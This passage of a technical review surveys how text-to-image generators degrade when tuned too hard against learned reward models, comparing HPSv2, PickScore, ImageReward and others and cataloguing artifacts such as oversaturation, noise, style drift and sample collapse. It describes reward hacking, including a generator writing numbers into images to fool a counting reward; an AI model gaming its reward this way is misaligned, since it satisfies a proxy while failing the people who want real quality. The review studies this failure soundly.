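# Visual artifacts of image generators over-optimized against learned rewards

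## How a learned score changes an image generator

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers usually train one in two stages. The first, pre-training on a large collection of captioned images, yields a base model that can depict almost anything but often does it badly. The usual failings, according to *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), are miscounted objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, and styles that most people dislike. The second, shorter stage trains the network to produce images that people prefer. Nobody can write that preference as a formula, so developers use a second network, called a reward model, which takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a single score meant to stand for human preference, beauty or prompt match.

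A learned score can diverge from the image quality it is meant to measure. Over-optimization, which many papers call reward hacking, means raising the score past the point where the images improve, so that they get worse as it keeps rising. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as optimization of an imperfect proxy that degrades performance on the true objective. The same faults tend to recur, among them garish colour, plastic-looking surfaces and faint grids. Explaining them requires knowing how a generator builds an image and how training on the score changes its weights.

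### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models, and both rest on one recipe: blend a clean image with random noise, then teach a network to undo the blend. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, write the blend as

x_t = α_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is pure noise, and α_t shrinks while σ_t grows as t increases. In a flow model the two weights are simply 1 − t and t, so t = 0 is the finished picture and t = 1 is static.

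Generation runs the recipe backward. The sampler starts from fresh noise. At each step the network takes the current blend, the time t and the encoded prompt c, and outputs a velocity v, the direction and size of the next change. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, give the step as

x_(i+1) = x_i + (t_(i+1) − t_i) · v(x_i; t_i, c)

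and take 40 of them per image. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

The generator fixes the layout and large shapes in its early steps, and the texture and exact colours in its last ones. McAllister and colleagues use this order to make pairs of similar images. They replace some of the noise with fresh noise midway, which changes the finer detail but keeps the layout that has already formed. Xu and colleagues saw the same order when they had the generator predict the finished image at each of 40 steps and scored each prediction. Every candidate scored low up to step 15. Good ones began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores reliably separated good images from bad only after about step 30.

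### What the reward models learned from

Many reward models start from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training makes the embeddings of matching images and captions more similar. CLIPScore uses the similarity between the two embeddings to measure how closely an image matches its prompt, and it uses no human judgments of quality.

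The LAION aesthetic predictor scores an image without using the prompt, so a generator can ignore the prompt without lowering this score. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* computes the score from CLIP's image embedding alone, through five linear layers with nothing nonlinear between them, which amounts to one weighted sum. The predictor's training data are ratings of single images, including two collections described in *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023): AVA, which contains ratings of photographs, and Simulacra, which contains ratings of generated images.

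The best-known preference models learned from comparisons instead. A person looks at two images for the same prompt and picks one, and training adjusts the network so that

P(image 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_1 − r_2))

where r_1 and r_2 are the two scores. Only differences between competing images matter here, and the competitors mostly came from the generators of the day. For an image unlike any of them the score is an extrapolation, and hard optimization tends to end up at exactly such images.

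| Reward model | Built on | Learned from | Takes the prompt | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP, image half | Ratings of single images | No | 59.9% |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | Captioned web images | Yes | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-text network | 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators | Yes | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | About 584,000 choices by users of a web app | Yes | 65.6% |
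| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices by contractors | Yes | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.17 million comparisons | Yes | 76.9% |

The last column, from *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), shows how often each scorer picked the same image as people did. Random choice would match 50% of the time. The test pairs come from HPSv3's own dataset, which gives HPSv3 an advantage, but the other scorers' agreement rates are low given that developers routinely use them as training targets.

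How people chose between images matters as much as how many choices they made. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) let users write their own prompts and choose between the results. PickScore, the model they trained on these choices, often selects a prettier image than plain CLIP does, though sometimes that image follows the prompt less closely. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues instructed annotators to rank the more attractive, cleaner image first even if the other matched the prompt better, and to let the prompt decide only when the two were about equally attractive. HPSv2 also works on images 224 pixels wide, so a 1,024-pixel image loses its finest texture before scoring. A later version, HPSv2.1, is also a common training target.

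Ma and colleagues argue that the older datasets lack good photographs and images from recent generators, so they added about 58,000 photographs and the output of newer models. But they chose the photographs by taking the top tenth of each category as scored by the LAION aesthetic predictor, so some of that predictor's preferences presumably carried over into their dataset.

Other rewards measure what an image contains rather than model people's taste. An object detector can check whether the things named in a prompt are present. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, built a reward from a detector's confidence scores and the areas of its boxes, and used it to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are more flexible. McAllister and colleagues give such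 a model the image and the question "Does this image match the caption", and convert the difference between its internal scores for "Yes" and "No" into a number from 0 to 100. These rewards leave colour and style largely unconstrained.

### How the score reaches the generator

Reward backpropagation treats the generator and the reward model as one long differentiable function. The program generates an image, scores it, and computes how each weight in the generator should change to raise the score. DRaFT, the version by Clark and colleagues, can follow the gradient back through all 50 sampling steps, but gradients explode over long chains, and following the gradient through only the last step gave the best trade-off between score and computation. Training this way still changed the earlier steps of sampling. ReFL, an earlier method by Xu and colleagues, stops sampling at a random late step,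 predicts the finished image from there, and scores that prediction. Both methods are fast. DRaFT raised the aesthetic predictor's score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient method. But the gradient specifies in fine detail which changes raise the score, including changes that no person would consider an improvement.

Policy-gradient tuning uses only the score of each sampled image. The sampler adds a little randomness at every step and generates a group of images for one prompt. In the group-relative methods Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, image i then receives an advantage, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, write as

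A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training shifts the velocities toward the random nudges that produced above-average images and away from those that produced below-average ones. This works for any reward, even a person clicking on favourites. But most of each nudge is unrelated to the score. McAllister and colleagues argue that only a small fraction of a typical update raises the reward, while the rest pushes the generator in arbitrary directions, and this drift accumulates. A fault can therefore appear because the score rises with it, or because drift produced it and the score barely depends on it. These two kinds of fault can look identical in an image but call for different remedies.

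The standard brake is KL regularization, a penalty for moving away from the base model. The goal becomes the average reward minus β times the divergence between the tuned and base models. Liu and colleagues derive the ideal solution:

tuned probability of x ∝ base probability of x · e^(r(x)/β)

With β = 1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an image's probability relative to another's by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. As β approaches zero, all the probability for a prompt concentrates on the top-scoring image, if there is only one. In flow models, this is implemented as a penalty on the distance between the velocities of the tuned and base models. A strong penalty preserves variety but also limits the improvements that the tuning was meant to produce.

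### What the faults look like

*Oversaturation* means colours more intense than the scene could plausibly have, such as neon grass or orange skin. The opposite fault is drained, greyish colour. A *colour cast* is one tint over the whole frame, easiest to spot on things that should be white or grey. *Hard contrast* means that tones shift toward black and white, and shadows and highlights lose detail. Even a black-and-white picture can have hard contrast.

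Over-optimized generators can strip texture from surfaces or add texture that doesn't belong. *Over-smoothing* removes fine texture, so that skin has no pores and cloth has no weave. It often comes with *gloss*, shiny highlights that make wood, fur and faces look like moulded plastic. *High-frequency noise* adds speckle or grain at the scale of a few pixels, most visible in a clear sky or on a plain wall. When the unwanted texture repeats at regular intervals, it forms a *grid or stripe pattern* that runs across object boundaries. McAllister and colleagues show horizontal and vertical stripes that recur for almost every prompt given to the same version of a generator, which is good evidence that the pattern comes from the model's weights rather than the subject of the image.

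*Style drift* is an unrequested change in rendering, such as a cartoon in response to a prompt for a photograph. Every object may be correct and well drawn, so a reader has to compare the image with the prompt or with the base model's output to notice the change. *Structural artifacts* are impossible or broken shapes. Hong and colleagues give warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body fused with a bear's head as examples. Base models also produce malformed limbs, so judging the reward's effect requires checking whether such shapes become more common with tuning.

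*Prompt neglect* covers missing objects, wrong counts, wrong attributes and wrong relations. In one example from the HPSv2 annotation guide, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, but one image shows elf-like ears where the horns should be. The guide still ranks that image first because the other is blurry and badly deformed. The ranking is sensible, but it creates a training example in which the image with the error is preferred.

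*Sameness across samples* means that images generated from one prompt with different starting noise show nearly the same subject in nearly the same composition. It can be seen only by comparing several images. Liu and colleagues call it diversity collapse.

### Guidance produces a similar look without any reward

Several of these symptoms can come from an ordinary sampling setting. Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference. In the notation of Clark and colleagues, the sampler uses

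(1 + w) · ε(x, t, c) − w · ε(x, t, ∅)

where ε(…) is now the network's prediction of the noise, ∅ stands for an empty prompt and w is the strength. At w = 0 the prompted prediction stands unchanged. At higher values the sampler overshoots it, which can also enlarge the velocity.

McAllister and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model, with and without guidance. Without guidance, the base model produced varied images, but they were of poor quality and matched their prompts badly. Guidance improved quality and prompt matching but reduced variety, and it gave the images what they call a "distinctive low-detail look". They also tuned the model both without guidance and with guidance on throughout. The run with guidance produced simpler, slightly less varied images with a characteristic high contrast. Missing detail and sameness, often listed as symptoms of reward hacking,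 can therefore appear in a model that has not been tuned on a reward, and high contrast in a tuned model can come from guidance rather than the reward.

Guidance also affects the learned rewards. Kirstain and colleagues generated their images at a range of guidance scales, and users usually preferred a scale of 9 to a scale of 3. PickScore learned from these comparisons, so tuning may raise PickScore partly by imitating the effects of guidance. Consistent with this, Clark and colleagues found that ReFL reached similar HPSv2 scores with or without guidance during training, and they suggest that the tuning may compensate for the lack of guidance.

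A fair test compares the tuned generator with its base model at the same guidance setting, and preferably with guidance off as well. McAllister and colleagues turned off both guidance and KL regularization in their main comparisons, reasoning that either can mask differences between tuning methods. If a study shows only strongly guided images from a tuned model, with no matching images from the base model, hard contrast in those images is weak evidence that the reward caused it.

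## What the first reward-tuned models looked like when pushed too far

The people who built the tuning methods were the first to describe these faults. The 2023 and 2024 papers that introduced DDPO, DRaFT and rival methods often included a few pictures from runs that had gone on too long. Each picture shows only that a fault can occur in one model under one tuning setup. The pictures are also dated, since most come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2, which later generators have overtaken, and the rewards were among the first to be trained.

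### Animals that turn into paintings

Several of these papers share a small test in which the prompts are the names of 45 common animals. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on this list with DDPO, using the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. The base model produced naturalistic animals, while the tuned model produced artistic drawings of them. This is probably because the predictor learned from 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated images mostly contain artwork, so switching to art moves the generator toward what the raters liked. A painting is a fair answer to "wolf" but not to "a photo of a wolf", so whether the change counts as a fault depends on the prompt. Scores also rose for 38 animals outside the list and, less strongly, for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs, so training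 had evidently changed the generator's style in general.

The paper's score curves need some caution because Clark and colleagues report a bug in the original code for the aesthetic reward. They compared DRaFT with a corrected rerun of DDPO, which reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images.

Style drift also appeared under a reward unrelated to beauty. In a second experiment, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description recovered. The prompts described the same 45 animals riding bicycles, playing chess or washing dishes. The images matched the prompts much better after training, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like. Black and colleagues offer two untested guesses about the cause. LLaVA may find simple cartoons easier to recognize, which would be a flaw in the reward. Or most pictures of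 dishwashing animals in the pre-training data may be cartoons, in which case any generator that gets better at the prompt will drift toward cartoons, whatever the reward.

These pictures don't show DDPO at its worst, because Black and colleagues chose not to study over-optimization and for each method hand-picked the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate. Their appendix on over-optimization shows two failures, both with other rewards. When they rewarded images for being hard to compress as JPEG files, the generator ended up producing high-frequency noise with no recognizable subject. When they rewarded it for drawing the right number of animals, it hacked the reward by writing the number into the picture instead. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA treated such text as evidence that the count was correct.

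The DRaFT paper shows the collapse for the aesthetic predictor. Clark and colleagues ran several methods on the 45 animals, and each time the images improved at first, then converged on very similar high-scoring pictures. They tried two fixes. The first was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the reward model during training so that the generator cannot rely on any one quirk of it. The images collapsed even with 95% of the reward model switched off. The second was a bonus for images that differed from others in the same training batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

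### A reward that never sees the prompt

The best numbers on this collapse come from the supplement to *PRDP*, which introduces a competing method with a built-in KL penalty. The paper reports tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 45 animals for 250 epochs of 512 images, or 128,000 scored images, then generating 64 images per animal from each model. It scored these with the aesthetic predictor and with two preference models not used in training.

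| Model | Aesthetic score (the training reward) | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untuned | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO, no KL penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, KL weight 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, KL weight 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, KL weight 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO pushed the aesthetic score close to the top of a ten-point scale, while both scores it wasn't trained on fell. HPSv2 dropped by 0.02, which is more than the difference between Stable Diffusion 1.4 (0.2695) and the much larger SDXL 0.9 (0.2773) in Clark and colleagues' results on the HPSv2 benchmark, though that benchmark uses other prompts. According to *PRDP*, the DDPO model ignored the prompt and generated similar images for every animal. PRDP with a weak KL penalty did the same, which suggests that the fault isn't specific to DDPO.

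The aesthetic predictor's score doesn't depend on the prompt, so the same image scores highest for "frog" and "tiger". A generator that learned to produce that image could return it for every prompt and get the maximum score. Only what the generator learned in pre-training makes it draw a frog for the prompt "frog", and each update can weaken that without lowering the score.

A KL penalty works here because it makes the objective depend on the prompt again. In the ideal solution given earlier, the tuned probability of an image is its base probability for that prompt, multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose that, for the prompt "frog", the base model produces a golden, painterly portrait once in a million images, and that this portrait scores two points more than an ordinary frog. With β = 1, the penalized optimum multiplies the portrait's odds by about 7, so it stays very rare. With β = 0.1, the factor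 is about 485 million, and portraits outnumber frogs by hundreds to one. (The weights in the table are on a different scale because PRDP's code averages over the 50 sampling steps, but a larger weight still means a stronger penalty.) With the strongest penalty, PRDP still raised the aesthetic score by almost two points, and both outside scores ended slightly above the base model's.

*PRDP* treats HPSv2 and PickScore as measures of prompt match, but both also reward attractiveness, so a fall in either could mean that the frog has gone or that the picture has become ugly. At KL weight 1, HPSv2 is below the base model's score while PickScore is above it. The collapse at the extreme settings is visible in the pictures, but for the milder settings, checking whether each image contains the named animal would have been more informative.

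### Rewards that do see the prompt

Preference models such as HPSv2 and PickScore judge an image against its prompt, which reduces prompt neglect but doesn't eliminate it. Clark and colleagues tuned a generator on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The tuned model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time. But the tuned model sometimes produced richly detailed images for prompts that asked for a simple drawing, a milder form of prompt neglect in which the subject is right but the style is wrong.

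In side-by-side runs on the animal prompts, HPSv2 generally led to more colourful and less photorealistic images. Clark and colleagues also published uncurated samples from models tuned on HPSv2 alone and PickScore alone. They describe both models as overfitted, with less variety and photorealism than before.

The benchmark table gives some idea of how far tuning pushed HPSv2 scores outside their normal range. Eight untuned generators, from GLIDE to Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, have average scores between 0.2355 and 0.2786. Tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with the strongest version of DRaFT raised its score from 0.2695 to 0.3536, a gain about twice as large as the whole spread among those eight. Tuning it on PickScore, a different model of human preference, raised its HPSv2 score only to 0.2870, about a fifth of that gain. The rest may reflect some real preferences that PickScore misses,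 but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

Plain CLIP similarity should be the reward least likely to make a model neglect the prompt, since CLIP was trained only to match images to text. Clark and colleagues tried it briefly on the raccoon prompt. The CLIP score rose as intended, but image quality degraded after many steps, which shows that a reward can preserve the subject without protecting the rest of the image.

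Published results conflict on whether tuning on a prompt-aware reward improves or worsens prompt match overall. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) applied DRaFT to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, with PickScore and with HPSv2 as the reward. The tuned models consistently had lower CLIP scores than their base models. Their images also looked more cartoonish, even for prompts containing the word "photo", and the researchers blame this for the low scores on photographic prompts. If that is right, part of the drop reflects the wrong style rather than missing objects.

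*DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a new Apple generator whose training ended with a DRaFT-like stage on HPSv2. During that stage, GenEval, a test of whether images contain the objects that the prompt describes, rose from 79.0 to 82.9. T2I-CompBench, which tests more complex combinations of objects and attributes, rose from 55.3 to 59.5, and the CLIP score rose slightly, from 34.2 to 34.7. But FID, a statistical distance between generated and reference images for which lower is better, worsened from 22.5 to 32.2. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the distribution of images and consider FID less reliable after fine-tuning. That is reasonable, although style drift would also move the images away from the reference set.

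The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that the models were optimized to different degrees. Chen and colleagues were preparing a model for publication and had good reason to stop training while its images still looked good, whereas Jena and colleagues wanted to study over-optimization and used an unregularized DRaFT model as an example of it. The base models also differed, though, and nobody ran the two training recipes side by side.

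### Fine noise under ImageReward

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods, using 1.5 million prompts written by real users. ReFL, the reward-backpropagation method from the ImageReward paper, raised the ImageReward score on held-out user prompts the most, from 0.170 to 1.290, compared with 0.845 for the paper's own policy-gradient method and 0.818 for DRaFT. Scores from an aesthetic predictor that none of the methods had trained on barely changed for ReFL (5.783 to 5.845) and fell for DRaFT (to 5.645).

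Pictures from successive ReFL checkpoints show that as the reward increased, the model learned to generate over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. Two of the three prompts in the appendix contain phrases such as "extremely detailed" and "intricate", which could explain some of the detail. The third specifies only a cyberpunk city as a digital painting in the style of Moebius, so the wording of the prompts can't be the full explanation.

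Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that methods such as ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they follow the reward model's gradient directly. This is plausible, because a gradient can find fine patterns that random sampling would rarely find. But their evidence is weak, because ReFL ended with a much higher ImageReward score than the policy-gradient model, so they compared a heavily optimized generator with a lightly optimized one. A fair test would compare the two at equal reward.

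The policy-gradient method includes a second training term that continues to train the generator on ordinary captioned images. In the paper's ablation, removing that term produced images that had grainy artifacts and looked less realistic after the same number of iterations. Grain can evidently appear without any reward gradient, and the second term may partly explain the method's clean pictures. ReFL had a similar term in these experiments, but DRaFT did not.

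In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested RAFT, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own highest-scoring images. When they used a reward for varied skin tones across a batch of portraits, it produced oversaturated, less realistic police officers, even though no model of beauty or preference was involved. Their ImageReward-tuned model drew people with a narrower range of skin tones than the base model did. On an index where 0 means an even split across four categories and 0.87 means everyone falls into one, the score rose from 0.567 to 0.659. Human raters liked this model's images, so the loss of variety would have been easy to miss by looking at single pictures.

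### Does the reward or the objective cause the collapse?

Clark and colleagues write that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards", and that efficient tuning methods are useful partly because they expose those deficiencies quickly. On this view, developers can use collapse to find where the reward differs from what people want, fix the reward, and train again.

Jena and colleagues quote this passage and reject it. They argue that collapse follows from the objective itself, however good the reward may be. The proof is short. Training seeks the distribution p(x) over images that maximizes the average reward

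∫ p(x) · r(x) dx, subject to ∫ p(x) dx = 1

A generator maximizes its average reward by producing only the highest-scoring images, because any other image lowers the average. If a single image has the top score, the ideal generator produces that image every time. If the reward also depends on the prompt, the ideal generator produces only the top-scoring image for each prompt.

The argument also explains why dropout did not fix the collapse. Randomly switching off parts of a reward model and averaging over the random choices gives another fixed function of the image. That function has its own highest-scoring image, and the generator collapses onto that image instead.

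This is mathematically correct, but "inevitable" overstates it, because the result describes only the optimum for a generator that can represent any distribution and is trained with no penalty for leaving the base model. A real network may never reach that optimum. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on their observation that variety dropped sharply even when they trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. For "an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn", the PickScore-tuned SDXL lost the base model's variation in pose and background.

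The proof also assumes that no two images tie for the highest reward. If a reward gave every good picture of a frog the same maximum score, a generator could produce all of them without lowering its reward. It would have no incentive to do so, but collapse would no longer be the only optimum. Existing preference models learn to rank images, so they nearly always score one good frog picture slightly above another. One could call this a flaw in the reward, which would make the two positions closer than they seem.

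More importantly, the theorem explains why a generator's images become alike, but not why they look bad. Under a perfect reward, a fully collapsed generator would return the best possible frog every time, with no noise or garish colour and the right number of legs. The winning image can look bad only if the reward scores bad images highly, as Clark and colleagues say. A flawed reward is also needed to explain the collapse *across* prompts in the animal experiments. The proof allows a different image for each prompt, and frogs and tigers merge only because the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt.

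So each side is right about a different symptom. A better reward should help with noise, colour and prompt neglect. Sameness calls for a change to the objective, such as a KL penalty or a reward computed on whole batches of images, which the proof doesn't cover. Batch rewards have had mixed results. Clark and colleagues' variety bonus was unsatisfactory, but Zhang and colleagues' skin-tone reward broadened the range of people in portraits, improving the balance index for a set of occupations from 0.556 to 0.453. A narrow, well-defined kind of variety may be easier to reward than variety in general.

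Jena and colleagues propose a third approach that doesn't change training. Their sampler uses the base model for the early steps, then gradually switches to the tuned model. This restores much of the variety while keeping most of the tuned look. The result fits the order in which generators work, since they set pose and layout in the early steps and any sameness in these has to enter then.

### Who picked the pictures

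Nearly all of this evidence was selected by researchers with a method to promote. Black and colleagues showed images from their own method, DDPO, just before it deteriorated, while Zhang and colleagues showed images from a competing method, ReFL, after it had deteriorated. Neither choice is dishonest, since both papers disclose it, but a reader who compared the two sets of images would conclude that DDPO is safe and ReFL is not, when the choice of checkpoints alone could produce that impression.

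The uncurated samples are more trustworthy. Clark and colleagues published them for HPSv2 and PickScore, and Jena and colleagues did so for their DRaFT models, so the loss of variety under those rewards is not a result of choosing which images to show. No uncurated samples document the noise under ImageReward. The published examples show that it happens, but nobody counted how often, so it could affect one image in ten or nearly all of them.

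The causes are even harder to identify because the runs differ in almost everything. The noisy images came from Stable Diffusion 2 tuned with ReFL against ImageReward, and the painted animals came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 tuned with DDPO against the aesthetic predictor. Guidance also differed, at 5 for DDPO, 7 for the ReFL images and 7.5 for DRaFT, and guidance alone can harden contrast and remove detail. Any of these could explain part of the difference between the noisy images and the painted animals.

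## Experiments that change only the reward model

Changing only the reward, while keeping the generator, tuning method and guidance the same, is a better way to find out which reward produces which fault. Several groups have done this since 2025, on very different generators. Their results agree that HPSv2 pushes images toward vivid colour but conflict on PickScore. A few published claims about other rewards have almost no evidence behind them.

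Experiments that change only the reward model usually train the generator for the same number of steps with each reward. But some scores are easier to raise than others, so these experiments can still compare a heavily optimized generator with a lightly optimized one, as happened in the comparison of ReFL with the policy-gradient method.

### Four rewards on Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues ran the fullest comparison. They used reinforcement learning to tune two versions of the generator Janus-Pro, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, for about 3,000 steps. One run used HPSv2 as the reward. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a fourth combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO.

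They tracked eight scores during training. HPSv2, the LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore and DeQA (which rates technical image quality) mostly measure how an image looks. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure whether it matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both.

Each run mainly raised the scores closest to its own reward. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the Grounding DINO and ORM scores, meaning the images matched their prompts less well. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM reversed the pattern, and the HPSv2, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. It is surprising that the HPSv2 run did little to raise PickScore, since PickScore and HPSv2 are both CLIP-based models of human preference.

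The images were consistent with the curves. Training on HPSv2 produced vibrant backgrounds and striking colours that became oversaturated and unrealistic, with less accurate objects and layout. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simpler scenes with the named object in the middle. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated. For the prompt "a photo of a cow", HPSv2 tended to lead to unnatural colours, while Grounding DINO and ORM often led to duplicated or distorted animals. A detector's score may drop little for a second cow, or a cow with a bent leg, as long as it still detects a cow.

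The HPSv2 run also broke down sooner. Hong and colleagues show the other runs to the end but plot only the first 1,200 steps of this one, because its scores began to collapse shortly afterward. The comparison therefore has the weakness described above, since at any given step the HPSv2 model may have been closer to collapse than the others.

The WISE benchmark is a set of prompts that require some world knowledge, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which should produce an image of mooncakes. The language model GPT-4o scored each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The 7B figures come from the supplement to Hong and colleagues' paper.

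| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

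On the 1B model, every reward improved every score, including realism under HPSv2. The untuned model's images are poor enough that an oversaturated picture with a recognizable subject is an improvement. On the 7B model, HPSv2 raised aesthetics by 0.10 but lowered realism by 0.07 and consistency with the prompt by 0.02, which is the pattern expected from over-optimization. On a second benchmark, HPSv2 barely changed the prompt-match score at 1B (0.506 to 0.507) but lowered it at 7B (0.542 to 0.521).

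Hong and colleagues write that the detector and ORM reduce realism, yet in this table GPT-4o rated the ORM model more realistic than the base model at both sizes. Plain, centred compositions may be dull without being a fault, particularly when the prompt asks for one object.

### Did tuning break the shapes or fail to fix them?

Hong and colleagues found structural artifacts under all four rewards. They call this a universal failure and argue that the generator exploits the rewards' inability to detect broken shapes.

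Their own numbers support a weaker claim. Hong and colleagues measure such faults with the "faithfulness" score from EvalAlign, another automated benchmark. The base models scored 0.764 (1B) and 0.869 (7B). Tuning lowered the scores to 0.757 and 0.854 with HPSv2 and to 0.756 and 0.861 with ORM, and raised them to 0.783 and 0.896 with Grounding DINO. These changes are small compared with the effect of adding ArtifactReward, a reward designed to penalize such faults, which raised the 1B HPSv2 run to 0.930.

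So the broken shapes were mostly there before tuning, and the rewards did little to remove them. If the base model already draws six-fingered hands, a developer won't fix them by training for fewer steps.

Janus-Pro also differs from the generators in most other studies because it is autoregressive. It builds an image as a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small patch, and predicts each token from those before it. It does not predict a velocity, and it has no late denoising steps in which fine texture settles. Faults that arise from the sampling process, such as the grids that appear in some flow models, may therefore have no equivalent in Janus-Pro. A bias toward vivid colour should transfer more easily, because HPSv2 scores only the finished image, but this inference has yet to be tested on a diffusion or flow model.

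### Nine rewards and two inpainting models

*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides such a test on a narrower task, inpainting, in which a model fills in a masked part of an existing picture. The study used BrushNet, a diffusion model, and FLUX.1 Fill, a flow model. For each masked picture and prompt, the untuned model generated 16 candidates, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became a training pair. The team repeated this with nine reward models and kept the default settings the same, including 2,000 training steps.

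They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward during training itself. For a preferred image w and a rejected image l, the loss is

−log σ(−β · [(L_w − L_w,base) − (L_l − L_l,base)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), L is the tuned model's error when it removes noise from that image, and L_base is the untuned model's error on the same image. The loss falls when the tuned model becomes better than the base at denoising the preferred image, or worse at denoising the rejected one. A larger β holds the model closer to the base.

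In this design the reward only sorts pictures that the base model already makes, not the strange images that hard optimization can reach, so the resulting faults should be mild. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests how mild, with a comparison of several tuning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using HPSv2.1 as the reward. Its policy-gradient method raised the score from 0.239 to 0.365, ReFL reached 0.357, and a version of DPO that generates fresh images during training reached only 0.241.

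Even so, HPSv2 and PickScore had visibly different effects. Pairs chosen by HPSv2 led to bright lighting, busy, detailed compositions and vivid colours, while those chosen by PickScore led to dimmer light, simpler compositions and muted colours. The side-by-side pictures cover only these two rewards and an ensemble that averages the rankings of all nine, so the study doesn't establish a characteristic look for the other seven.

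A follow-up paper, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-4 to score the results for brightness, composition and colour. For BrushNet, the HPSv2 version scored 79.2, 83.0 and 81.3, and the PickScore version scored 73.5, 75.0 and 70.6. For FLUX.1 Fill, the HPSv2 version scored 76.6, 74.5 and 71.0, and the PickScore version scored 76.1, 73.5 and 69.8. The HPSv2 version scored higher on all three measures for both models, but the colour gap was about 11 points for BrushNet and about 1 for FLUX.1 Fill.

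This table has no row for the untuned models, so it shows that PickScore leads to less vivid images than HPSv2 does, but not whether PickScore makes a generator's colours more muted than before training. There is some indirect evidence that it does so in BrushNet, where training on PickScore's choices slightly lowered the HPSv2 score on both test sets, from 27.51 to 27.32 on one and from 23.08 to 22.93 on the other. The images therefore moved away from what HPSv2 rewards. In FLUX.1 Fill, the same training raised the HPSv2 score slightly.

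### Why the same bias can help or do nothing

Shen, Yuan and colleagues also used GPT-4 as an overall judge. It gave each result up to 40 points for aesthetic quality, 30 for structural coherence and 30 for matching the prompt. BrushBench and EditBench are sets of inpainting tasks.

| Pairs chosen by | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
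|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
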